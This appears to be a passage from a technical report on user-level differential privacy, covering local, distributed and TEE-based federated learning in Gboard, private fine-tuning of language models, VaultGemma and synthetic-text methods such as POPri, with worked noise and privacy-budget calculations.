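The noisy average alone would have an error of 11.2 points for everyone. Personalisation removes almost all of the noise's effect for a user with 100 records or more, but very little of it for a user with a single record. The users with the most records therefore benefit most, and they are also the ones whose contributions a cap reduces.

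A language model has millions of parameters, so a phone needs far more data than it would for a one-parameter model before its own examples can make up for what the shared model lacks. With too little data, the phone's model may memorise those examples. One compromise is to train most of the network together and keep a small part on each device. The devices then send updates for fewer parameters, which reduces the total noise, but the shared part can still miss patterns that are common only in a small group of users.

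Training a separate model for each group of similar users would capture more of those patterns. But one person's contribution is harder to hide in a smaller group, as with languages that have few speakers, and the group a person is placed in can also reveal something about them.

The argument for training the personal part without noise also fails when the client is not one person. A hospital that adapts a shared model to its own records may keep its data private from other hospitals, but its doctors and others who use the adapted model could still learn something about its patients. To protect the patients, the hospital would have to train the personal part with differential privacy too.

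## What does it cost to protect users from the server as well?

Central DP protects users only if the server keeps their updates secret and adds the noise. There are three main ways to avoid trusting the server to do this. Each phone can add all the noise it needs before it sends anything (local DP). The phones can each add a little noise and use cryptography to reveal only the sum of their noisy updates (distributed DP). Or the server can train the model inside protected hardware that lets outsiders verify which code it is running.

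### Adding all the noise on each phone

Suppose each of n phones holds an update of length at most S, and the noise multiplier is z. Under central DP, the server adds noise with standard deviation zS to the sum, so the average has noise of zS/n. Under local DP, every phone adds noise of zS to its own update. The n independent noises partly cancel when the server adds them up, which leaves √n · zS in the sum. The average then has noise of

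√n · zS / n = zS/√n.

With n phones, local DP leaves √n times as much noise in the average as central DP does, or about 81 times as much for a typical Gboard cohort of 6,500 phones. A local-DP round would need 6,500² phones, or about 42 million, to reduce the noise to the level central DP achieves with 6,500.

For a model with 6.4 million parameters and a multiplier of 7, the noise vector in the average is about 2.7 times S long under central DP and 220 times S long under local DP. The average update can't be longer than S, so under local DP the noise would hide almost everything the phones had learned. A better way of adding noise can reduce the error by a constant factor, but not by √n. *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) argues that constant factors matter more here than they do for running time, because recruiting more people is often expensive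 or impossible.

Protecting all of a user's data from the server, instead of a single example, causes little additional loss of accuracy. *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (2024) found that for bounded data, the error shrinks at the same rate under either guarantee, unlike in central differential privacy.

*Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (Canonne, Gentle and Singhal, 2025) shows how a company could test whether people use all emojis equally often while protecting each user from the server. Each phone gets a set containing half of the emojis and reports one bit for whether most of its owner's emojis came from that set. To protect the owner, the phone sometimes flips the bit at random. If the set accounts for 51% of all emoji use, a single emoji comes from it with a probability of 51%, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected under equal use.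 But for someone who has used 101 emojis, the probability that most of them came from the set is 58%. The bit is then far more informative, and hiding it takes no more randomness. In the paper's algorithms, the number of users needed is roughly inversely proportional to the number of emojis per person, provided that everyone's emojis come from the same distribution.

Local DP is therefore more practical for simple statistics than for training. Google used it to discover new words for Gboard, but InfoQ (2025) reports that the company has since switched to a system that is based on protected hardware and covers more than 900 languages. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* says that the new system's source code is public.

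### Sharing the noise among the phones

Under distributed DP, each phone adds noise with 1/√n of the standard deviation that the sum needs. With 6,500 phones and a total noise multiplier of 7, that is 0.087 times S. If the server sees only the sum, one round has ρ ≈ 0.010, or ε ≈ 0.98 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the same as under central DP. If it sees a single phone's message, ρ is about 66 and ε about 144, so the method's privacy depends on hiding individual messages from the server.

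Secure aggregation hides each phone's value from the server by adding a random mask to it, with the masks chosen to add up to zero. The phones count modulo a fixed number, so values start again from zero when they reach it, like hours on a clock. Suppose three phones hold the values 12, 30 and 25 and count modulo 100. Their masks are 71, 55 and 74, which add up to 200, or zero modulo 100. The phones send 83, 85 and 99. Each number looks random to the server, but together they add up to 267, or 67 modulo 100, which is the sum of the three original values.

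Masks of this kind require whole numbers, while the entries of a model update are fractions. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out how to convert the updates without losing much accuracy or privacy. Each phone does the following:

1. It clips its update to length S and divides every entry by a grid spacing γ, so that one step on the grid equals 1.
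2. It applies a random rotation, the same one as all the other phones, so that no single entry is very large.
3. It rounds each entry up or down at random. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 with a probability of 70%, which is correct on average. If rounding makes the whole vector too long, the phone rounds it again.
4. It adds noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, a version of the bell curve that only produces whole numbers.
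5. It reduces each entry modulo m and sends the result through secure aggregation.

The server undoes the rotation and multiplies by γ. If each phone's noise has standard deviation σ in the original units, the guarantee for the sum is approximately

ρ ≈ S²/(2nσ²),

the same as if a trusted server had added Gaussian noise with variance nσ². The exact value is slightly higher because rounding can lengthen an update. The sum of several discrete Gaussians also isn't quite a discrete Gaussian, but the difference is tiny. For two of them with a variance of 3 each, it changes the logarithm of any outcome's probability by at most about 10⁻¹².

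### Accuracy, privacy and communication

The modulus m determines how much data each phone must send. With 16 bits per parameter, m is 65,536. A coarser grid causes larger rounding errors, but a finer grid makes the numbers larger, so their sum may go past m and wrap around. In the example with three phones, a true sum of 110 would appear as 10.

Larger cohorts and stronger privacy both need more bits, because they increase the sum or the noise in it. Kairouz and colleagues show that, for d parameters and without constants and logarithms, the error stays close to that of central DP if

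m ≥ n + √(ρn³/d) + √(d/ρ).

Doubling the number of phones therefore adds at most 1.5 bits per parameter, and reducing ρ to a quarter of its value adds at most one bit, both modest increases for training a model.

In the experiments, 16 bits or fewer were enough to come close to the accuracy of central DP. But when a model was trained to predict tags for Stack Overflow posts, 12 bits were too few for training to converge except at the weakest privacy level, ε = 15.

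The values of ε in these experiments rely on amplification by sampling, so they don't apply to the server, which has the list of selected users. In one test, a noise multiplier of about 0.5 gave ε ≈ 10 against outsiders. Against the server, the same multiplier would give ρ = 10, or ε ≈ 34 at δ = 10⁻⁶, for a person who took part in five rounds. The experiments show that training with distributed noise can be as accurate as training with central noise, but not that it gives equally strong privacy against the server.

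Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, report that 12 bits per parameter were enough to match central DP in Google's production tests. An update for a model with 6.4 million parameters then takes 9.6 megabytes, compared with 25.6 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter. Secure aggregation adds traffic because the phones also exchange keys and encrypted backup information. The original 2017 protocol adds about 1.5 megabytes per phone with 6,500 phones, according to the formula in *Efficient Sparse Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020).

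Secure aggregation adds proportionally more communication when each person has very little to send. *The communication cost of security and privacy in federated frequency estimation* (Chen, 2022) considers a server that counts how many people hold each possible item. Suppose 1,000 people each hold one of a million words. Without security, each person can send their word in about 20 bits. With the obvious secure method, each person sends a masked number for every possible word, which takes about 10 million bits. Chen gives a secure method that needs about 20,000 bits per person, ignoring constants, and proves that no secure method can do substantially better.

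### Dropouts, fake phones and weak guarantees

When a phone drops out, its share of the noise is missing from the sum. If 10% of the phones drop out, the variance of the noise falls by 10% and ρ rises by about 11%. If half drop out, ρ doubles. The server can add the missing noise before it releases the model, but this protects users only from outsiders, because the server has already received the less noisy sum. To allow for dropouts, each phone can add extra noise from the start, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

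The phones also have to stay online through several rounds of messages. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) says this has limited how widely Google can use secure aggregation. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) uses several servers instead. Each phone splits its noisy gradient into random-looking pieces and sends one to each server. No server can read the gradient alone, but all of them together could, so users have to trust that at least one won't cooperate with the others.

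Fake phones are a more serious threat. If the other 6,499 phones in a round are fake and add no noise, only the real phone's small share of the noise hides its owner's update from the server. In the example above, ρ would be 66 for that round instead of 0.010. Hartmann and Kairouz add that a malicious server could interfere with the exchange of keys. Their guarantee therefore holds only against an "honest-but-curious" server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. In 2024, Daly and colleagues still considered a scalable defence against fake phones an open problem.

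Google has used distributed DP for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. The formal guarantee was weak, with an ε in the hundreds. The noise still reduced the models' memorisation of planted test examples by more than half, which is useful evidence about one kind of leak but doesn't rule out better attacks.

Daly and colleagues explain that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee because the system couldn't select phones at random. More noise would have made the model less accurate. DP-FTRL avoids this problem on a trusted server by subtracting part of the noise it added earlier, which requires remembering that noise. Under distributed DP, nobody knows the total noise, and most of the phones that produced it are no longer taking part. The noise is therefore independent from round to round, so although distributed DP can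 match central DP within a round, it does worse over a long training run.

### Training inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer designed to keep the computer's operator from seeing inside. The processor encrypts the area's memory and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the exact code running there. A phone can check the attestation before sending any data.

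TEEs can replace secure aggregation. In Meta's Papaya system, phones compute their updates and TEEs on the server add them up. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for farms, in which raw data stays on each farm's computers and a TEE combines the models and adds noise.

Google moved the training itself to the server. Its researchers describe the system in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, a paper from September 2026, and Google's announcement followed on 2 October. It works as follows:

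1. A developer writes the training program. Google publishes it in a public log as part of an access policy, which also contains digital fingerprints of the software that may run it.
2. Each phone obtains an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in TEEs. The phone checks that the log contains both the service's software and the access policy. It then encrypts its training data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
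3. Once enough phones have uploaded data, the server starts the program. The key service gives the decryption keys only to TEEs that run the software and the program in the policy.
4. The program trains the model on the decrypted data, adds noise, and releases only the noisy models to Google.
5. The keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days, and nobody can decrypt the data after that.

Encryption alone would not stop an operator from running the same program repeatedly. If the operator could repeat a round 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the results would reduce the noise to a tenth. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the design behind Google's system, points out that reusing the same noise wouldn't protect users either. The operator could run the program once with a person's data and once without it, then subtract one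 result from the other to cancel the noise.

The key service therefore records the program's progress whenever it releases a result. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because it would then release a second version of the round-200 model with different noise.

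*DIST-FL* (2026) reports that earlier TEE-based systems for federated learning are vulnerable to such rollbacks, and to a server that manipulates what goes into and out of the TEE. DP-FTRL is especially hard to protect because it has to keep track of earlier noise. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2026) instead proposes using a small, short-lived TEE to produce proofs of the server's actions, which some of the participating phones check. In the paper's tests, this added only a small, constant amount of work for the phones.

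The program in Google's design adds all the noise itself, so the guarantee for a real user holds even if every other phone is fake. The next table compares the three approaches for one round with 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 7, assuming the cryptography and the hardware work.

| Approach | Noise in the average, relative to S | ρ against the server | ρ if all the other phones are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
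| Local DP | 8.7% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Distributed DP | 0.11% | 0.010 | 66 |
| Central DP inside a TEE | 0.11% | 0.010 | 0.010 |

### Results from Gboard

Google compared the new system with its older one on Gboard language models. The older system trained on the phones and used timers to limit how often each phone took part.

| Measure | Older system | TEE-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones whose data was used (Japanese) | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
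| maxP after 5,000 rounds (English) | 8 | 3 |
| minSep after 5,000 rounds (English) | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 (English) | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| ρ in the live test (English) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time for the model in the live test | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the live test, each model ran on 3.5 million phones. People typed at about the same speed with both models and changed the keyboard's suggestions about as often, but the new model used a third of the older model's privacy budget. Google had adjusted the older model's ρ to what it would have been with the same kind of noise mechanism, so the improvement isn't due to a newer mechanism.

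The live test covers only one language, and Google tried only one configuration per model. The results are still strong evidence that the design works in production, because they come from a real product and measure both the model's accuracy and how people type.

### Why scheduling the data after collection helps

Under the older system, participation in each round depended on which phones were available. For the Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days of training, but 20.5 million never received any work. Another 6.5 million received some but never finished it, for example because their owners unplugged them. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, were more likely to take part.

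The privacy calculation has to cover the phone with the worst pattern of participation. Suppose there are 12 phones, and three take part in each of eight rounds. Each phone could take part twice, four rounds apart. But if the server has to take whichever phones are available, one that is always charging might take part four times while others never do. The server then has to add enough noise to protect that phone.

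Once the encrypted data is on the server, the program can use every upload once before it reuses any. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 used per round, the English model can train for about 1,815 rounds before the first repeat, which matches the reported minSep apart from rounding. In 5,000 rounds, the program uses each phone's data at most three times.

This schedule reduced the noise needed for the same ρ by 46%. If participation patterns stayed the same, the older system would have needed about 12,000 phones per round to get an equally precise average.

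Knowing the schedule in advance also lets Google choose the best noise pattern for it instead of guessing minSep. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* reports that the better pattern makes the model more accurate at the same noise multiplier, so the multipliers in the table understate the improvement.

Developers can also limit the noise by ending training when a pass over the uploads is complete. In the English example, three passes take about 5,445 rounds. One more round would use some people's data a fourth time, and the whole run would need more noise.

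The disadvantage is that data arriving after training starts can't be used in that run. Waiting longer to start brings in data from more people but leaves less time to train before the keys expire. If the keys last 30 days and Google collects data for six, it has 24 days left for training.

### Objections to the hardware approach

The most obvious objection is that people's raw data leaves their phones. The 2021 survey defined federated learning as training in which that data stays on the phone. In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a new definition based on whether people keep control over their data, which programs may use it, and what privacy those programs guarantee. They argue that encryption and TEEs can hide each person's data from the operator just as well as keeping it on the phone.

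That is true only while the hardware is secure. A break-in would expose more under the new design, because an attacker would get the raw data the TEE trains on, which is what people typed. Breaking into a TEE that only combines updates would expose just the updates.

Google could have kept the training on the phones and used TEEs only to combine the updates, as *Private Computation Space* does. But an update is only useful for the version of the model that the phone trained, so phones would still have to be online at the right time. The server could not collect updates for a week and then spread them evenly over thousands of rounds, as it can with raw data. Most of the improvement in privacy comes from this.

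TEEs can also leak information through side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Eichner and colleagues explicitly exclude side channels, physical attacks and processor flaws from what their first design protects against. Excluding physical attacks is awkward because whoever runs the data centre has access to the machines. The researchers reply that such attacks require great sophistication and have no known defence.

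Gascón and Raykova, at Google, write that researchers regularly find new side channels and will probably keep finding them. Their solution runs secure aggregation inside a TEE, so that an attacker who breaks the hardware still can't read any individual's data. Each phone sends its data in a single encrypted message, and small groups of phones help decrypt only the noisy total.

This second layer is promising, though it was designed for statistics about how well Android's safety features work. It can add up encrypted numbers, but Google's training program has to compute gradients from each person's text. Using the same protection for training would probably mean computing the updates on the phones again, which would bring back the scheduling problem.

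Users also have to trust the chip makers. Google's system uses processors from AMD and Intel, and every other check relies on those companies' signatures. Eichner and colleagues argue that this divides trust between two parties, so people's data is safe as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody on the operator's side tries to exploit a flaw in it. In the older system, a dishonest operator could have removed the noise without needing a hardware flaw. The new system therefore protects users better against a dishonest operator, but it doesn't offer the mathematical certainty of local DP.

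Publishing the code helps only if someone competent reads it. In a sample policy in Google's paper, the program stops with an error if the ρ it calculates is above 0.58, but an auditor has to confirm that the calculation is right and that the program adds the noise. Developers can also load secret settings, or private code for processing each user's data, while the program runs. Auditors can't see these, so they have to make sure that nothing loaded this way could weaken the guarantee. The attestation covers only the server, and phones rarely have suitable TEEs, so users still have to trust the app that prepares and encrypts their data.

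Finally, the models are small. The largest that Google has trained with the new system have 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for training on phones at about 10 to 20 million. The new system has not yet exceeded the old one's size limit, but its own limit no longer depends on a phone's memory and battery. The experiments used as few as 14 server machines. Google expects much larger models to need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between them.

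## Can large language models be trained with user-level privacy?

The models that Google trains for Gboard have millions of parameters, while language models that can rewrite an email or hold a conversation usually have billions. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most phones have. Training it requires at least another 16 gigabytes for the gradients, and in ordinary federated averaging each phone would also have to upload a 16-gigabyte update every round.

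Researchers have reduced these demands by training only some of the parameters, or by estimating gradients in ways that need less memory. But Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* that the phone still has to store the whole model.

Companies still want to learn from what users write and say, because public data often differs from it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* gives the example of contractors who talk to an AI assistant for a research dataset. They are likely to speak more clearly and guardedly than real users, and to resemble each other more. A company could fine-tune a large model on real users' text on its own servers, but user inference attacks can reveal whose text the model was trained on.

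### Two ways to protect a user on a server

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of DP-SGD that protect whole users. Chua and colleagues independently studied the same two. Ganesh and Charles (2025) note in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that both versions wouldn't work on phones because they rely on random sampling.

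Example-level sampling works as follows:

1. Before training, the server keeps at most G examples from each user.
2. At each step, it includes each remaining example in the batch with probability p.
3. It computes a gradient for each example and clips it to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and divides by the expected batch size B.

User-level sampling works like DP-FedAvg, except that each sampled user contributes the average gradient of up to G examples instead of an update from several local training steps. The server clips each user's average to length C, sums the clipped averages, adds noise with standard deviation σC, and divides by M, the expected number of sampled users. One user can therefore change the sum by at most C and the result by at most C/M, so the privacy calculation is the same as for DP-SGD with one example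 per user.

Under example-level sampling, one user can change the sum by up to GC, and the result by up to GC/B, if all of the user's examples land in the same batch, which is very unlikely. With G = 16 and p = 1%, a batch contains none of the user's examples 85% of the time, one 14% of the time, and two or more 1% of the time.

Charles and colleagues used this to calculate the exact user-level guarantee. The number of the user's examples in a batch, X, follows a binomial distribution with G trials and probability p. In the worst case, all the user's gradients have length C and point the same way. An attacker then has to tell apart

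N(0, σ²) and N(X, σ²)

from one draw per training step, with distances measured in units of C. Standard software can compute the resulting ε and δ.

In an example with 2,000 steps and p = 1%, ε grew almost in proportion to G. The generic group privacy bound grew exponentially, because the conversion multiplies δ so much that the example-level δ has to be extremely small. With low noise and larger G, this bound gave no finite ε.

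### When each method adds less noise

For a fair comparison, both methods should compute the same number of gradients per step. If user-level sampling takes G examples from each of M users, that number is B = GM. Using E for example-level and U for user-level sampling, the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient is

σ_E · C_E / B for example-level sampling, and

σ_U · C_U / M = σ_U · G · C_U / B for user-level sampling.

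User-level sampling has the extra factor G because the same computation covers fewer users than it would individual examples. Example-level sampling needs a larger noise multiplier σ_E to protect users who have several examples in one batch. Charles and colleagues suspect that σ_E never has to be more than G times σ_U when both methods use all G examples that each user has, but they have proved this only for a related measure of privacy.

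A lower clipping norm can make up for the factor G. If a user's 16 gradients have the same length but point in unrelated directions, their average is a quarter as long, so C_U can be a quarter of C_E. If they all point the same way, their average is as long as each gradient, so C_U can't be lower than C_E. User-level sampling therefore does best when each user's examples are varied.

### What the experiments found

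Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on two text datasets. The first had 136 million examples from 342,477 Stack Overflow users. The second had 708,241 examples from 8,759 news websites, with each website treated as one user. They tried 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 gradients per step, with ε from 1 to 64 for Stack Overflow and from 1 to 32 for the news dataset.

On Stack Overflow, user-level sampling was at least as accurate as example-level sampling in every setting, with the largest advantage at small ε and with a lot of computation. On the news data, it was more accurate in many settings, but example-level sampling could be better when there was little computation. It is less clear which method is better on the news data when ε is small. Charles and colleagues wrote in 2024 that user-level sampling did especially well there, while Ganesh and Charles wrote in 2025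 that this was one of the cases where example-level sampling was better.

Both methods beat the original model, which was not fine-tuned, in all settings. However, the values of ε are suitable only for comparing the methods. The privacy calculation assumes that the server draws a fresh random sample at each step, but in the experiments the server shuffled the data and went through it in order, which can give weaker privacy. For the news data, the calculation also assumes ten times as many websites as the dataset contained.

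Trying many values of G takes a lot of computation for a large model, so Charles and colleagues looked for rules of thumb. For example-level sampling, the median number of examples per user worked well as the cap, about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on the news data. For user-level sampling on Stack Overflow at ε = 4, the best approach was to take one example from each user until there were 512 users per step, and only then take more from each. Earlier federated experiments had used 1,000 users with 256 examples each to save communication. With about the same computation, 4,096 users with 64 examples each gave a better model.

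Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 125 million parameters, on the Enron emails, protecting each sender, and separately on summaries of books, protecting each book. The table gives the perplexity on unseen text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

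| ε | Emails, example-level sampling | Emails, user-level sampling | Books, example-level sampling | Books, user-level sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |
| No privacy, ten records per unit | 19.53 | 18.64 | 25.62 | 24.12 |

The two private methods differ by less than 1% in every row, but privacy raises perplexity substantially. With user-level sampling on the emails, perplexity is 52% higher at ε = 8 than without privacy, and 79% higher at ε = 1. The increase is smaller on the book summaries, but raising ε from 0.5 to 8 hardly helps either method. The collection covers only about 180 books, so the private models may not have learned much from it.

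The comparison is also slightly unfair to example-level sampling. If a sender had fewer than k emails, Chua and colleagues repeated some to reach k, which adds no new information. The median sender had two emails, and k was at least two in all their tests.

The choice of text mattered more than the choice of method. Example-level sampling worked best with each sender's longest emails. User-level sampling worked best when the server joined all of a sender's emails and took a random chunk at each step. At ε = 1, this gave a perplexity of 34.0, compared with 35.7 for the shortest emails.

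Chua and colleagues also tested whether Asi and Liu's filter, which has the best theoretical error, would help. The filter adds less noise than ordinary user-level sampling only if most users' gradients differ from each other by no more than about a tenth of the clipping norm. In both collections, they differed by about the full clipping norm, which is too much for the filter to be useful.

### Larger batches and more people

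*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* examines how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model, larger batches and more training steps. The experiments trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 to 778 million parameters. The amount of computation is approximately

6 · M · B · S · T

arithmetic operations, where M is now the number of parameters, B the number of sequences in a batch, S the number of tokens in a sequence, and T the number of steps.

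Private training needs large batches to average out the noise, whereas ordinary training can split the same text into many small batches or fewer large ones with similar results, up to a point. Large batches use compute that could otherwise go toward a larger model, so the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and 10 billion without. At ε between 1 and 10, private models typically do best with 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with the usual rule of 20 for ordinary models.

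More computation eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the error hardly falls beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model has 114 million parameters. Reducing the error further requires data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. The paper estimates that training a 1-billion-parameter model well would require data from a billion people, ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations.

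The experiments assume that each person contributes one sequence. If people contribute more, the number of people is still what matters for a user-level guarantee. The results apply only to training from scratch, and the paper leaves fine-tuning to future work. A pretrained model has already learned the language, so it can improve with far fewer people, as it did with Stack Overflow's 342,477 users.

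*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, trained entirely with differential privacy. It follows the scaling laws closely. Training took 100,000 steps, with an average of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. With a noise multiplier of 0.61, the noise in the averaged gradient, measured across all billion parameters, has a length of about 4% of the clipping norm.

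VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers sequences of text, and extending it to whole users would be hard. Its collection of 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, more than the number of people alive, so a user-level version would have far fewer units to hide each person among.

### What small adapters contribute

Developers can also train fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and adds a correction to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and training changes only these. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 4 have 32,768 entries in total, 512 times fewer than the original 16.8 million. If the noise in each entry stays the same, the noise vector is about 23 times shorter.

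Chua and colleagues found that LoRA made no significant difference to accuracy in their experiments. Its main benefit is probably that the server needs less memory to hold the separate gradients it clips. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning each private model with adapters took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. The adapters' scaling factor was 512, compared with 32 without privacy. The larger factor strengthens the effect of the trained weights without adding more noise to the gradients.

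### Which models protect users, and which protect sequences

The number of parameters in private language models has grown much faster than the number with a guarantee for whole users.

| Model | Parameters | What the guarantee covers | Reported ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard's models up to 2024 | Millions | One device | 0.994 to 13.69 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on Enron emails | 125 million | One sender | 0.5 to 8 |
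| Model fine-tuned on Stack Overflow | 350 million | One user | 1 to 64, for comparison only |
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | 2 |

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single training sequence, with an ε of up to 2, and may not cover a whole document. Longer documents fill several sequences, and the training data can contain up to seven copies of the same document, each counted separately. The simple group bound multiplies ε by the number of sequences, which gives up to 14 for a short document that appears seven times and up to 200 for a blogger whose posts fill 100 sequences.

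The model still seems to memorise very little. Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Earlier Gemma models sometimes did. But it is much weaker than those models and performs roughly like ordinary models from five years earlier. On a test of general knowledge it scored 11%, compared with 40% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6% for a version of GPT-2.

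Most newer research still protects units smaller than a user's full data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* protects individual documents, which gives user-level privacy only if each document belongs to a different person. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects individual prompts, although a regular chatbot user may write thousands.

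The tools have become easier to use, however. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, June 2026) presents the software behind VaultGemma as a way for companies to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data. A company that wants a user-level guarantee would still have to group its data by user and choose one of the two sampling methods.

### Training on synthetic text instead

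A company can also use private data to produce synthetic text, then train any model on that text. If the text is generated with user-level DP, every model trained on it has the same guarantee, because post-processing preserves DP. Developers can reuse the text without using more of the privacy budget, and they can read it to find out what is wrong with a model.

Artificial text is not automatically private, because a generator can reproduce parts of its training data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* calls the belief that such text is automatically private "a common and dangerous misconception". With enough data and computation, the best text comes from a large model that the company has fine-tuned on the real text with DP. For a user-level guarantee, this fine-tuning must protect whole users, which brings back the problems described above. The fine-tuning is also impossible if the text has to stay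 on phones that can't hold the model.

Hou and colleagues avoid this with a method called POPri, in which phones only score artificial texts. In their main cost example, each round has these steps:

1. On the server, an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3, writes ten short texts for each of 1,800 prompts.
2. The server sends each phone a list of 384 numbers for every text, which summarises its meaning.
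3. The phone computes how similar each of the 18,000 texts is, on average, to its owner's own texts. It clips the list of scores to length 1 and adds a small share of the noise.
4. Secure aggregation gives the server only the noisy total.
5. For each prompt, the server takes the texts with the highest and the fifth-highest score, and trains the large model to prefer the former.

After several rounds, the large model generates a synthetic dataset. The server uses this dataset to train a model with 82 million parameters, which is small enough to send to phones.

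One user can change the vector of total scores by at most 1 in norm, however much text they have, so the privacy guarantee covers all of their text. The server compares the best text with the fifth-best because the worst is too different for the model to learn much from the comparison, and noise could easily reverse the order of the best two.

The researchers tested POPri on abstracts of biology papers and on speeches from the US, British and Canadian legislatures. They chose texts published after Llama 3's training data ended, so the model couldn't have seen them. The table shows how often the small model predicted the next token correctly, with ε = 1 for the private methods.

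| Training of the small model | Biology abstracts | Speeches |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| DP-FedAvg on the real text | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| DP-FTRL on the real text | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Earlier synthetic method, Private Evolution | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| POPri | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Real text without privacy | 72.2% | 74.5% |

POPri scores 3.6 percentage points lower on the abstracts and 3.2 lower on the speeches than training on the real text without privacy. It still achieves 69% and 48% of the improvement from that training, respectively, far more than federated training on the real text does.

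Noise doesn't seem to explain most of the remaining loss, since POPri was no more accurate at ε = 7. The same is true of DP-FedAvg, so its poor result here is weak evidence that federated training with privacy can't do better. The test also treated each abstract or speech as a separate user, so it didn't cover people who have thousands of texts, or the differences between users that make user-level privacy hard.

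POPri moves most of the computation to the server. With 1,000 clients per round, each phone uploads 18,000 numbers instead of the 82 million it would send in federated averaging, while the server needs almost four hours of GPU time per round. Google Research has proposed CTCL, a method that needs less computation because it uses a generator with 140 million parameters instead of fine-tuning a model with billions.

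Synthetic text can also be limited by what the large model is able to write. Hou and colleagues give the example of a model that writes only English and a user who writes only Spanish. All the texts the user's phone scores are then irrelevant, and its scores may even make the results worse. Training directly on the user's text would avoid this problem.

### What companies use

In July 2025, Xu and Zhang reported in *Synthetic and federated* that every production Gboard language model trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy. These small models predict and complete words. The keyboard's proofreading feature uses a large language model, which Google fine-tuned on synthetic text instead.

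Some of this text involves no user data. Google asked a large public model to pick out web text that people might discuss on their phones and turn it into chat messages, or to invent conversations between family members. Small models pretrained on the result were 22.8% more accurate at predicting words, in relative terms, than models pretrained on ordinary web text. The difference was only slight after both were trained privately on users' phones. Xu and Zhang still consider that private training critical for the models they release.

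For proofreading, Google had its Gemini model insert typical typing and grammar mistakes into synthetic messages to produce pairs of wrong and correct sentences. A small model trained with federated learning and DP then helped identify the pairs most like real typing, and these pairs received more weight. User data thus influences the large model, even though that model never trains on it.

Besides the small model, the process also uses information about users from live tests. According to *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025), Google chose the weights partly by predicting the results of live tests in which people used different versions of the large model. A user-level guarantee for the whole process would have to cover those results too.

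As of late 2026, POPri and direct fine-tuning of large models under user-level DP both still seem to be confined to research. There appears to be no public report of a product whose model has billions of parameters and a user-level guarantee for the text it was trained on. Xu and Zhang expect trusted execution environments (TEEs) and privately fine-tuned generators to improve synthetic text, but by September 2026 Google had reported training only small models in its TEE-based system.

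## How much protection does a reported privacy budget give?

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* reports ρ = 0.215 for the English language model that Google trained in protected hardware and ρ = 0.641 for the Gboard model it was compared with. The standard formula converts these to ε of about 4.7 and 8.3 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. None of these numbers directly measures how much an attacker could find out about a Gboard user.

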